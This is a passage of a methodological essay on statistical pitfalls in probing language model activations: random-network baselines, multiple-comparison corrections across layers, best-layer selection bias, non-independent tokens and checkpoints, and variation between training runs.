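R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. It was about 0.45 for the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers. (The first version of the paper gives the embedding figure as about 0.12, which a revised version corrects.) So the embeddings already contained a good deal of information about location, and the random layers made some of it harder for the probe to read. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end.

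### Twenty networks and twelve layers

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for a single test at a cut-off of 0.05. But BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests lowers the cut-off to 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so no layer could have passed, however good its probe was. Reaching that cut-off takes at least 239 random networks, since 1/240 equals 0.05/12. The revised version of the paper uses 100, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.0099. That is still too high for 12 separate tests, though researchers could combine the layers into a single test.

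The significant part-of-speech results in the first version must therefore be uncorrected. If none of the 12 layers were better than random networks, and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 44 percent. Because the layers of one network are closely related, the true chance is probably lower, but significant results in several neighbouring layers are also not independent confirmations.

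The negative results for sentiment are also weaker than they look. To be significant at 0.05, a layer had to beat all 20 random networks. A layer that beat only 19 had a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095, and so failed the test.

The reported effect sizes are useful because, unlike the p-values, they aren't limited by the number of networks. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues report a Z of about 25 for the final layers against the random networks. Z is conventionally the difference between the real score and the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. A Z of 3 and a Z of 25 are very different results, but both would usually give p = 1/21. Twenty networks estimate the standard deviation with a standard error of roughly 16 percent if the scores are normally distributed, so a true Z of 2 would be very unlikely to appear as 25. The advantage of the final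 layers is therefore convincing even without a corrected p-value, although this argument, unlike the p-value, depends on the shape of the distribution.

A large Z can correspond to a small difference. If the random networks' R² values had a standard deviation of 0.004, a Z of 25 would mean a difference of 0.10. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the difference would be 0.025. Studies should therefore report the difference in R² alongside Z. Méloux and colleagues also report a Z of about 100 for the embeddings against guessing, but it uses a different baseline, so the two Z values can't be compared directly.

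### Encoded or learned

One objection to these tests is that a random network preserves much of the information in its input. Pimentel and colleagues show that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the sentence itself, provided that BERT never gives two different inputs the same activations. They point out that activations drawn at random would almost certainly all differ too, so the argument doesn't depend on training.

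On this view, a probe shouldn't have to do better on a trained network than on random ones to show that a property is encoded. Suppose a linear probe predicts sentiment with 80 percent accuracy from a trained network and 79 percent from random ones. Sentiment is then linearly decodable from both, and the right comparison for that claim is a probe trained on shuffled labels. The narrow gap instead casts doubt on the claim that the network learned to represent sentiment.

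Méloux and colleagues accept that a probe can find information that a network merely inherits from its embeddings. They criticize researchers who report linear decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept. Random networks are a better baseline for that claim than guessing, because they show what the architecture and the input can provide without training. Claims that a property "emerges with scale" are usually of this kind, because they are about what larger models learn.

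Training may make many properties of a text easier for a probe to read, so beating random networks doesn't show that the trained network has a specific representation of the property being tested. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, or that another training run would give the same result, since each experiment compared its 20 random networks with a single trained one.

The comparison between trained and untrained networks can also depend on the dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that many test items in common probing datasets also appear in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, simple memorisation could classify 97 percent of the test items. They removed the items that memorisation could solve and tested trained and random versions of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. In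 11 of 17 datasets, the random networks lost more accuracy than the trained ones. For example, on a task that divides sentences into phrases, the accuracy of linear probes fell by 12 percent for trained BERT and 25 percent for random BERT. In four of the other six datasets, memorisation could solve few of the items.

The gap between trained and untrained networks also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman in which the two had almost the same part-of-speech accuracy, but the trained networks did significantly better when the probes had fewer training sentences. A probe on an untrained network may need to see most words before it can label them. A trained network may give similar activations to words that play similar roles, so its probe could label words it has not seen. A small gap on a large, repetitive dataset is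 therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing relevant.

Méloux and colleagues suggest several alternatives that take less compute than randomising the whole network, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint. They also suggest rotating the activations at random, but this doesn't work for testing the accuracy of most linear probes. Difference-of-means probes and logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights give exactly the same scores when they are refitted to activations that have all been rotated in the same way. Every rotation therefore ties with the real result, so p = 1 even for a perfect probe.

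A study of several model sizes needs a separate random baseline for each size. Larger models usually have more activations per layer, which gives the probe more weights and may help it even when the network is random. Suppose the probe's AUROC rises from 0.80 in a small model to 0.88 in a large one, while the average for random networks of the same sizes rises from 0.70 to 0.78. The property is more decodable in the larger model, but the advantage over a random network is 0.10 at both sizes.

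## Choosing the best layer, and why the choice favours larger models

Researchers who probe every layer of a model often report only the best layer's score. Larger models tend to have more layers, so their best score is chosen from more attempts. Even if neither a small model nor a large one carries the information the probe is looking for, the larger one will tend to score higher. Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, use best-layer scores.

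### The highest of many noisy scores

One roll of a fair die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5. Picking the best layer has the same effect on probe scores. If a probe is useless, its AUROC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out items averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12·n₊·n₋)).

If a probe performs at chance, the standard deviation of its AUROC, σ, is 0.029 for 200 positive and 200 negative items, and 0.092 for 20 of each. If the layers were independent and their scores roughly normal, the expected best AUROC would be 0.5 + c·σ, where c depends only on the number of layers. It is 0 for one layer, 1.82 for 18 layers and 2.43 for 80. The expected largest distance from 0.5 in either direction is slightly greater, because unusually low scores also count.

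| Test items | Layers | Expected best AUROC | Expected largest distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 + 200 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 200 + 200 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 200 + 200 | 80 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 20 + 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 20 + 20 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 20 + 20 | 80 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Choosing the best layer gives the 80-layer model an advantage over the 18-layer model of less than 0.02 with 200 items of each kind, and about 0.05 with 20 of each. An advantage of 0.05 could easily be mistaken for a real improvement. The expected excess depends more on the number of test items than on the number of layers. Quadrupling the items halves it, while going from 20 layers to 80 raises it by about 30 percent.

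Real layers are correlated, because each one transforms the output of the previous one and the researcher tests them all on the same items. *CogBias* (2026), which probes language models for cognitive biases, found that the weights of probes on adjacent middle layers had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with less than 0.3 for distant layers. Correlation shrinks all the excesses in the table for more than one layer. If 80 layers behaved like ten independent ones, the expected best AUROC on the larger test set would be 0.54 instead of 0.57. The gap between the two models could disappear if the correlation extends over a fixed fraction of a model's depth rather than a fixed number of layers, because both models would then have about the same number of effectively independent layers.

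### Folded AUROC

Researchers sometimes fold the AUROC, replacing a score A with 0.5 + |A − 0.5|, so that 0.3 becomes 0.7. This makes sense for a single activation if nobody predicted its direction, because an activation that is reliably lower for true statements is as informative as one that is reliably higher.

A trained probe is different because it has already learned a direction from the training labels. If its held-out AUROC is 0.42, it tends to rank new items the wrong way round, but folding changes the score to 0.58. Chance deviations above and below 0.5 no longer cancel, so a useless probe on a single layer has an average folded AUROC of 0.52 with 200 items of each kind and 0.57 with 20.

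Folding can also reverse a trend. If the AUROC falls from 0.55 to 0.45 to 0.35 over three model sizes, the folded scores are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.65. A researcher can avoid this by fixing the direction on the training items and reporting the unfolded test score. A researcher who has a good reason to fold must also fold the score from every shuffle.

### Shuffled labels in a medical study

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers in four models with two to eight billion parameters. They used a language model to rewrite 500 exam questions and their answers in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical notes. For each model and style, they probed every second layer and reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test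 items.

As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which they present as evidence that the probes trained on real labels detect correctness. But the scores reported for real labels come from the best layer, so they should be compared with the best layer's score under shuffled labels. That score averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style, and reached 0.622 for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on text written in a patient's style. With real labels, the same model's best layer scored 0.613 on clinical notes.

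Mishra and colleagues report average real scores of 0.71 to 0.77 for the four styles in this comparison, still well above all 16 shuffled scores. Their conclusion therefore holds, but the margin is smaller than the figure of 0.488 suggests.

The shuffled scores also show how easily a trend can appear by chance. Averaged over the four styles, the best-layer score is 0.540 for the model with 26 layers, 0.554 for 28 layers, 0.560 for 32 and 0.574 for 34. Most of this rise is probably coincidence, because it is much too steep to come from the bias described above. The researchers probed about 13 layers in the shallowest model and 17 in the deepest, and that difference should add only about 0.005 even if the layers were independent. Unequal depth therefore explains almost none of the rise in the real scores on textbook questions, from 0.733 in the smallest model to 0.802 in the largest.

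Mishra and colleagues call their choice of layer stable because a median of eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped with the best layer's. This is reassuring about the choice of layer but not about its score. If one layer is far better than the rest, it scores highest in almost any sample, and its score has little bias. But when eight layers are about equally good, the top score is biased upward, because it usually belongs to the layer whose score was raised most by chance.

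The choice of layer also affected their main result, the loss of AUROC when a probe trained on textbook prose is tested on other styles. The average loss was 0.095 when they picked the best layer separately for each style, but 0.160 when they picked one layer using only textbook items. Some of this difference may reflect real variation in the best layer between styles. But someone using the probe on a new style would have no labelled answers to help them pick a layer for it.

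### Choosing the layer on separate items

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of items and measure its score on another:

1. Divide the items into training, validation and test sets, keeping closely related items together.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Choose the layer with the highest score on the validation set.
4. Score that layer once on the test set and report the result.

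Bajwa and Poesio chose among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, so their choice could not bias the test scores. When items are scarce, nested cross-validation lets every item serve as a test item. The researcher chooses a layer for each test fold using only the other folds, then averages the test scores across folds. The chosen layer can vary between splits. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the most common choice accounted for only 16 of 50 splits, and the layer just before it accounted for 13. The average score therefore describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any one layer.

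Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much the choice matters in models of the brain's electrical activity. They define the selection penalty as

π = max(test score over all layers) − (test score of the layer chosen on validation items).

The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In nine of 36 cases, choosing the layer on the test items reversed the comparison between the best layer and the output layer. The penalty probably overstates the upward bias, because it can't be negative and it also includes any loss from choosing a worse layer on the validation items.

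The difference can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 language models for facts about words, such as their last letter. The best layer's score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than the score when the layer was chosen on separate data, and the gap did not grow with model depth. But the study probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so deeper models had no extra chances at a high score. Probing the same number of layers makes the comparison between sizes fairer, though it doesn't remove the bias.

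Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used nested cross-validation to check their probes of answer correctness. They report a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2 7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large, and call both negligible. Biases this small don't undermine a claim that the probes work, since all 11 models scored at least 0.80. But 0.026 is nearly as large as the difference between their two Qwen2 models, which scored 0.91 and 0.94.

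### Fixing a relative depth in advance

A researcher can also avoid the choice by deciding beforehand to probe every model at, say, half its depth, so that each model has only one attempt. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023), a study of bias in language models, found that accuracy peaked on average at 49 percent of the depth. It then used the middle layer to study bias on other tasks.

The main problem is that the best depth varies. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the best layer was the last one in all three GPT-2 models and lay between 46 and 75 percent of the depth in the other eight models. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested GPT-2 Small and BERT on four kinds of bias each, and the best layer was the first or second in five of the eight combinations. If the best depth shifts as models grow, probing at a fixed depth can create a false trend. Suppose a property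 is easiest to read at half depth in a small model and at three-quarters depth in a large one. Probing both at half depth could show a fall in performance even if their best layers are equally good.

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to combine the layers into one statistic before seeing the results. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a test for whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, uses a single pre-registered statistic, so it needs no correction for the number of layers.

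### The max-statistic test

Researchers may want to search all the layers and still have a valid p-value for the best one. If they test 18 independent layers that carry no information, each at a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 60 percent. With 80 layers it is 98 percent.

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they test many thousands of locations in a scan. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, explain a solution that Holmes and colleagues had introduced to the field in 1996. Applied to a probe, it works as follows:

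1. Fit and score a probe at every layer with the real labels, and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Refit and score all the probes, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then calculate the p-value as for a single probe, using these highest scores.

This works because at least one layer gives a false positive exactly when the highest-scoring layer exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain scans. Controlling the error rate for the maximum therefore controls it for the whole search. The corrected p-value for any other layer is the share of maxima in the same distribution, including the one from the real labelling, that equal or exceed that layer's real score.

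*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used this test on a probe for true statements. In each of 200 shuffles, it randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs of statements, repeated the search over 29 layers, and recorded the best AUROC. No shuffle matched the real score, so p = 1/201.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. Separate shuffles would make the layers look more independent than they are, which would usually make the shuffled maxima too high and cause the test to miss some real effects. With other statistics, separate shuffles can produce false positives instead. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) tests for a run of five adjacent layers above a threshold. Such runs are rare when layers are independent, so separate shuffles would make a chance run look more significant than it is.

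The Bonferroni correction ignores the correlation between layers. Suppose the best of three layers scores 0.64, and the researcher runs 99 shuffles. Each layer reaches 0.64 in two shuffles, but these are mostly the same shuffles for every layer, so there are only three in which any layer reaches 0.64. The best layer's uncorrected p-value is 3/100, which Bonferroni multiplies by three to give 0.09. The max-statistic test gives 4/100, or 0.04.

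If the layers were independent, the two methods would give nearly the same result. In *Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall–Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence*, Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) point out that most corrections are too strict for correlated tests. They show that the Westfall–Young procedure, the general form of the max-statistic test, has the best possible power for a broad class of problems as the number of tests grows.

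Bonferroni also needs more shuffles. Reaching 0.05 with 80 layers takes at least 1,599, compared with 19 for the max-statistic test. Each shuffle requires refitting a probe at every layer, but this is fast with ridge regression, a linear method that penalises squared weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can calculate the matrix once per layer and reuse it for every shuffle. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

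A significant result for each model still doesn't establish a trend. A small and a large model may both have p = 1/201 while the large model's best score has more upward bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) deals with a similar problem in measuring how alike two models' activations are. Researchers often take the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. Two 18-layer models have 324 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so chance similarity can grow with depth. The paper rescales the observed maximum T to

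max((T − c)/(1 − c), 0),

where c is a high threshold from the shuffled maxima and 1 is the highest possible similarity. The result is 0 if the observed score doesn't exceed the threshold and 1 if the similarity is perfect.

Rescaling best-layer AUROCs in the same way can overcorrect, because the shuffled maxima show the bias when no layer carries the information. The bias is smaller when a few layers are clearly better than the rest. Choosing the layer on separate items is therefore better for comparing model sizes, while the max-statistic test is better for testing whether any layer of one model carries the information.

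### Width and the number of training items

Larger models also tend to have more activations in each layer. In the medical study, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has 2,304 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 4,096. The extra dimensions make it easier to separate true items from false ones, however the items are labelled. For example, there are six ways to label two of four items true. If the items lie on a line, a single threshold can separate the true items from the false ones in only two of those six cases. If they are the corners of a triangular pyramid in three dimensions, a plane can do so in all six.

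Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier with d weights and a constant has a 50% chance of perfectly separating 2(d + 1) randomly labelled items, if the items have no special alignment. That number is 4,610 for the Gemma model and 8,194 for the Llama model. A probe trained on 6,000 randomly labelled items would almost never separate the classes perfectly in the Gemma model, but almost always would in the Llama model. Comparing training accuracy would therefore favour the larger model even if neither model carried the information.

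Held-out scores remove this advantage. If the labels are random, a probe's AUROC on new items averages 0.5 however many dimensions it has. But if the activations do carry the information, width can still affect how well a probe learns from a fixed number of items, because the extra dimensions may contain useful information or mostly add noise. When Cho and colleagues reduced GPT-2's activations to the directions most closely related to the labels, the held-out AUROC was 0.76 with three dimensions and 0.62 with 32.

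To separate the effect of width from that of the information in the activations, a researcher can reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probe. Random projections can do this without using labels. If the reduction uses labels, the researcher must fit it on the training items alone and refit it for every shuffle. Matching dimensions may discard more of the wider model's information, so the full-width scores are worth reporting too, and both comparisons are worth repeating with different numbers of training items. If a gap between two models closes as the training set grows, the probe probably needed more examples in one model than in the other.

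## What counts as an independent observation

Two observations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. The usual formulas for standard errors require independence, and permutation tests require exchangeability, which is a weaker condition. Probing studies often violate both. A language model's response can contain hundreds of tokens (words and word fragments), and neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, resemble one another because each comes from further training of the previous one. Counting every token or checkpoint as a separate observation can therefore greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

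### Tokens from the same response

A researcher gave 50 multiple-choice questions to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and recorded layer 10 activations at every token, more than 10,000 tokens in total. The researcher trained a logistic regression to identify which of the 50 responses each token came from. In five-fold cross-validation, the regression was right over 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance. The researcher suspected an error because the accuracy was so high, but a random forest classifier still reached 65 percent.

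Splitting the tokens at random makes this task easy, because about four-fifths of each response's tokens end up in the training set, so nearly every test token has close neighbours there.

Putting tokens from the same response in both the training and test sets can invalidate a study whose labels belong to whole responses. For example, if a probe is trained to predict whether the model's final answer will be correct, every token in a response has the same label. The probe can then succeed by recognising the response and recalling its label, even if the activations carry no information about correctness. With 25 correct and 25 wrong answers, a probe that does this for 90 percent of tokens and guesses on the rest would be about 95 percent accurate. A linear probe can do this because the activations have far more dimensions than there are responses.

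Grouped cross-validation fixes this by keeping all the tokens from one response in the same fold. Training then includes no tokens from the test responses, so the probe cannot memorize their labels.

The researcher also has to shuffle labels by response rather than by token, reassigning the 50 labels among the 50 responses and giving every token its response's new label. The table shows roughly what happens if the labels are unrelated to the activations. The third and fourth rows assume the extreme case in which the probe makes the same prediction for every token in a response.

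| Split by | Shuffle by | Accuracy with real labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | About 95% | About 50% | Almost always a false positive |
| Token | Response | About 95% | About 95% | Few false positives, but almost no power |
| Response | Token | 50%, give or take 7 points | 50%, give or take 0.5 points | False positives about 45% of the time |
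| Response | Response | 50%, give or take 7 points | 50%, give or take 7 points | A valid test |

The mistake in the third row is the easiest to miss, because the researcher has already split the data correctly. The real accuracy varies as if there were 50 observations, while the shuffled accuracies vary as if there were 10,000, so a chance deviation of a few points looks much too large to be chance.

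Shuffling by response reduces the number of possible labellings. This doesn't matter with 50 responses, but eight responses allow at most 70 balanced labellings, however many tokens they contain. If the label varies within each response, the researcher can shuffle within responses instead, which stops differences between responses from explaining the result.

Grouped splitting corrects the test score but doesn't improve the probe's training. The probe may still learn patterns peculiar to the training responses, and adding more tokens from those responses can make this worse. The neuroscientist once dealt with this by keeping only one token from each response.

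A standard formula shows how much information related tokens provide. If n tokens come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between two tokens in the same group, the effective number of independent observations is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

Here r measures how strongly the probe's success on one token predicts its success on another. With 10,000 tokens in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of tokens to about 480. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 100, and a correlation of 1 to 50.

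The same researcher and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared two measures of how sentences in a model's reasoning affect one another. Each of 20 responses gave between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of values. Suppose each response had 10,000 pairs, and the two measures agreed in 11 responses and disagreed in nine. Pooling the pairs would give 110,000 in favour and 90,000 against, which would be 45 standard errors from an even split if the pairs were independent. But if each response counts as one observation, the result is no better than chance would often produce, since 20 coin flips give at least 11 heads 41 percent of the time. The researchers calculated one correlation per response and found that 18 of the 20 were positive. Twenty coin flips give at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 tries.

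### Checkpoints from one training run

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied how a probe's accuracy changes as a model trains. They used Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI developed and released with many checkpoints. Each prompt lists six entities and a one-word task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the right task from a pool of 25. Ravulapalli and Chadha compare its accuracy with 1/6, because a probe could do that well just by detecting which six tasks are in the prompt and guessing among them.

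In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next across all seven, so Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the ranking by training step and the ranking by accuracy, was 1. The reported exact p-value of 0.0004 comes from counting orderings. Seven accuracies have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, of which one always rises and one always falls, so a two-sided test, which counts both, gives p = 2/5,040.

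The calculation is exact only if the accuracies are exchangeable. In that case, the second is higher than the first with probability 1/2, the third is the highest of the first three with probability 1/3, and so on up to 1/7 for the last. Multiplying these gives 1/5,040. The probabilities fall because each checkpoint has to beat all the earlier ones and has no advantage from coming later.

But checkpoints from the same training run are not independent. Training changes the previous weights only slightly, so a checkpoint that follows a high score is likely to score high too. If accuracy is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an independent change that is equally likely to be up or down, the probability of six rises in a row is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 79 times the 1/5,040 for independent checkpoints. Counting six falls in a row as well gives 1/32, or 0.031, instead of 0.0004.

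A random walk isn't quite the right model either. Accuracy can't go above 1, and noise from a limited set of test items makes reversals more likely, so a perfect rise would be rarer than 1/64. If changes tend to persist, because the network is partway through learning something, a perfect rise would be more common than that. So 0.031 shows how much the p-value depends on an assumption we can't check with seven points, and is not a corrected p-value.

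Training does not always produce a steady rise, either. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints on four kinds of task and scored progress on a set of milestones. On this measure, 66 of 191 units went backwards during training.

Ravulapalli and Chadha report other trends from the 1.4-billion-parameter model. For example, the accuracy gap between the best layer and the final layer also widened at every step, again with p = 0.0004. This result comes from the same training run, so it isn't a second, independent source of evidence that training has this effect.

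### What the binding study can still claim

Ravulapalli and Chadha have good evidence that accuracy rose in this model. A second implementation, which shared no analysis code with the first, was run on every public checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972. Even with only a few hundred prompts, the choice of items could not plausibly explain such a large increase. The second implementation makes a programming error less likely, but it used the same weights, so it adds no evidence about what would happen in another training run.

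Their results for other models are more informative on that question.

| Model | Checkpoints | ρ between training step and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9 | −0.24 |
| Pythia 410M | 10 | +0.47 |
| Pythia 1B | 14 | +0.89 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 7 | +1.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 7 | +0.96 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 14 | +0.85 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 6 | +0.03 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 17 | +0.68 |

The two smallest Pythia models had no significant trend and finished at or barely above the baseline. The three larger ones finished between 0.65 and 0.71, about four times the baseline. The OLMo-2 family, from another developer, gave a mixed result, though the checkpoints for its seven-billion-parameter model covered only an early part of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their release omits the program that produced the OLMo-2 figures, so nobody can check how it chose the layers.

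If we count each model once, seven of the eight correlations are positive. Coin flips would give at least seven positives 3.5 percent of the time. For the Pythia models alone, four of the five are positive, and coin flips would give at least four 19 percent of the time. These figures are much less impressive than 0.0004, but they treat each model as one observation. They are still optimistic, because all the Pythia sizes saw their training data in the same order, and a quirk of that order could affect them all.

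Another of their results shows that a p-value from one run's checkpoints is weak evidence about the next model. They compared two probes that each used only part of the activations. One used the directions that most affect the model's score for the right answer, and the other used the directions that best separate the average activations for different tasks. In the four smaller Pythia models, the first probe got worse relative to the second during training (ρ between −0.81 and −0.90, all significant). In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ρ was +0.36 and not significant.

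### Trend tests for correlated series

Statisticians have developed trend tests that allow for serial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring values in a series to be alike. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, start from the Mann–Kendall test, which uses the statistic

U = (pairs in which the later value is higher − pairs in which it is lower)/(all pairs).

One simulation used series that had no trend but a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring values. With a cut-off of 5 percent, the ordinary test found a rising trend in 18.3 percent of series with ten values and 20.6 percent of series with 1,000, so longer series did not reduce the false positive rate.

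Romano and Tirlea's version divides U by an estimate of its standard deviation that accounts for the correlation between nearby values. It then compares the result with the same calculation on shuffled series. The false positive rate was 3.5 percent with ten values and 4.9 percent with 1,000.

This correction doesn't make the test reliable for a study of seven checkpoints. The proof applies only as the series becomes very long, and the correction can fail on shorter ones. With 50 values and a correlation of −0.6 between neighbouring values, it gave 19.2 percent false positives. With seven values, the standard deviation is so poorly estimated that a zigzag can score higher than a steady rise. The formula gives a score of 2.7 for seven values in perfect order, but 3.5 for the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4. The method also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour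 stays the same over time. A random walk isn't stationary, because it drifts further from its starting point as time passes.

A simpler solution is to repeat the training and calculate one number per run, such as late accuracy minus early accuracy. If accuracy is equally likely to rise or fall and the runs are independent, the probability that it rises in all of ten runs is 1/1,024, however strongly the checkpoints within each run are correlated. Public checkpoints make this possible for some small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs, with several seeds for each model size.

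### Checkpoints with identical weights

Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia because some of its supposedly different checkpoints had the same weights. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the problem through five generations of uploaded files. In the current standard version, two of the file formats repeat one set of weights at every checkpoint, almost identical to the final weights of a sister model trained on deduplicated text. A third format contains the sister model's weights at each step. Depending on the file format, a researcher could therefore measure the same weights repeatedly or study the training of a different model.

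Duplicates are the extreme case of dependence because the second copy adds no information. Suppose a researcher has four different checkpoints whose accuracies are in perfect order. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4!, or 0.083. If three of the four appear again under the next label, there seem to be seven checkpoints. The seven accuracies, three of them repeated, have 630 distinct orders, so the p-value falls to 2/630, or 0.003.

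A content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can identify duplicate checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the same hash, their contents are almost certainly identical. Xun required a different hash for every checkpoint, found the faulty files before collecting any results, and switched to a verified copy. Ravulapalli and Chadha count only checkpoints with distinct weights.

A series can be flawed even when its models have distinct weights. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already excluded the same model size because of a possible mismatch between its checkpoints and the order of its training data. Li also found "convincing but not conclusive" evidence that EleutherAI mistakenly trained the deduplicated version on the standard text. He says EleutherAI is now fixing the corrupt files.

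### Items, runs and models

The unit of replication is what a researcher must sample repeatedly to support a general claim. For a claim about one model, the unit is the item, or the group of items when items are related. For a claim about a training recipe, it is the training run, and for a claim about language models in general, it is the model family. A study that tests thousands of items on one model therefore has only one observation for a claim about recipes or about language models in general.

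Xun's study shows how easily the number of units can be mistaken for the number of independent observations. Xun anticipates the objection that six model sizes provide little statistical power, and replies that the main findings rest on up to 191 units instead of a regression on six points. But all the units come from six training runs. They can describe those runs in detail, but they don't establish what a seventh would look like.

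An average over models comes closer to supporting a general claim. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), an earlier study of the binding task, reports that when models answer wrongly, probe accuracy exceeds the baseline by 0.196 on average across models (95 percent interval 0.101 to 0.296). An interval like this applies to new models only if it reflects the variation between models as well as between prompts.

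Suppose a researcher trains M models with the same recipe and tests each on n fresh items. The standard error of the average accuracy is

√(σ_run²/M + σ_item²/(M·n)),

where σ_run is the standard deviation of true accuracy between training runs and σ_item is the standard deviation of the result on a single item. If the true accuracy is around 80 percent, σ_item is about 40 percentage points. Take σ_run to be three points for the sake of the example, since only repeated training can measure it.

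| Models | Items per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.8 |

Testing a hundred times as many items barely helps, because the first term doesn't contain n. Testing four models on 400 items each helps much more, even though that is only 1,600 tests in total.

The neuroscientist who ran the token experiment advises interpretability researchers with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data, because it is usually cheap, and to aim for p < 0.001. This advice is good for claims about one model. In psychology, more data often means more participants, who are the unit of replication for claims about people. In a probing study, it usually means more prompts for the same network, which can lower the p-value without strengthening a claim about other networks. The researcher also warns that independence is the one assumption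 nobody can safely violate, and that warning applies here too.

Training more networks is far more expensive: as Li notes, EleutherAI used 64 A100 processors to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

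## Variation between training runs

Refitting a probe takes far less compute than retraining a language model, so most error bars in probing studies reflect only variation between probe seeds. They can't measure how much a result would change if the language model were retrained with a new seed, because every refit uses the same network.

### Probe seeds, fine-tuning seeds and training seeds

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked probes across 37 checkpoints, taken 1,000 steps apart, from the early training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. One probe classified actions whose morality depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Averaged over four seeds, this probe began to work at step 5,000, and the individual seeds ranged from 4,000 to 7,000.

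All four seeds used checkpoints from the same training run, so the range does not show how far the onset might move in a new run. Even within this one run, the range is wide enough to complicate the paper's finding that this ability appears before sensitivity to syntax, which the paper dates to step 6,000.

Some researchers repeat only the last stage of training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, so they spent several weeks building five more training sets. They then ran one set-up three times, changing only the fine-tuning seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item benchmark. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. They estimated the error from the choice of items at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at about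 twice that.

The three runs started from the same pretrained weights, so even this gap leaves out any variation from pretraining. The seed also affected some properties much more than others. The three models scored 56.2, 35.6 and 54.0 on logic questions, but all of them reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A researcher therefore can't assume that the variation between runs for one property applies to another.

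The repeated runs in the public collections described below differ in both initial weights and data order, so they show the combined effect of the two but not how much each contributes.
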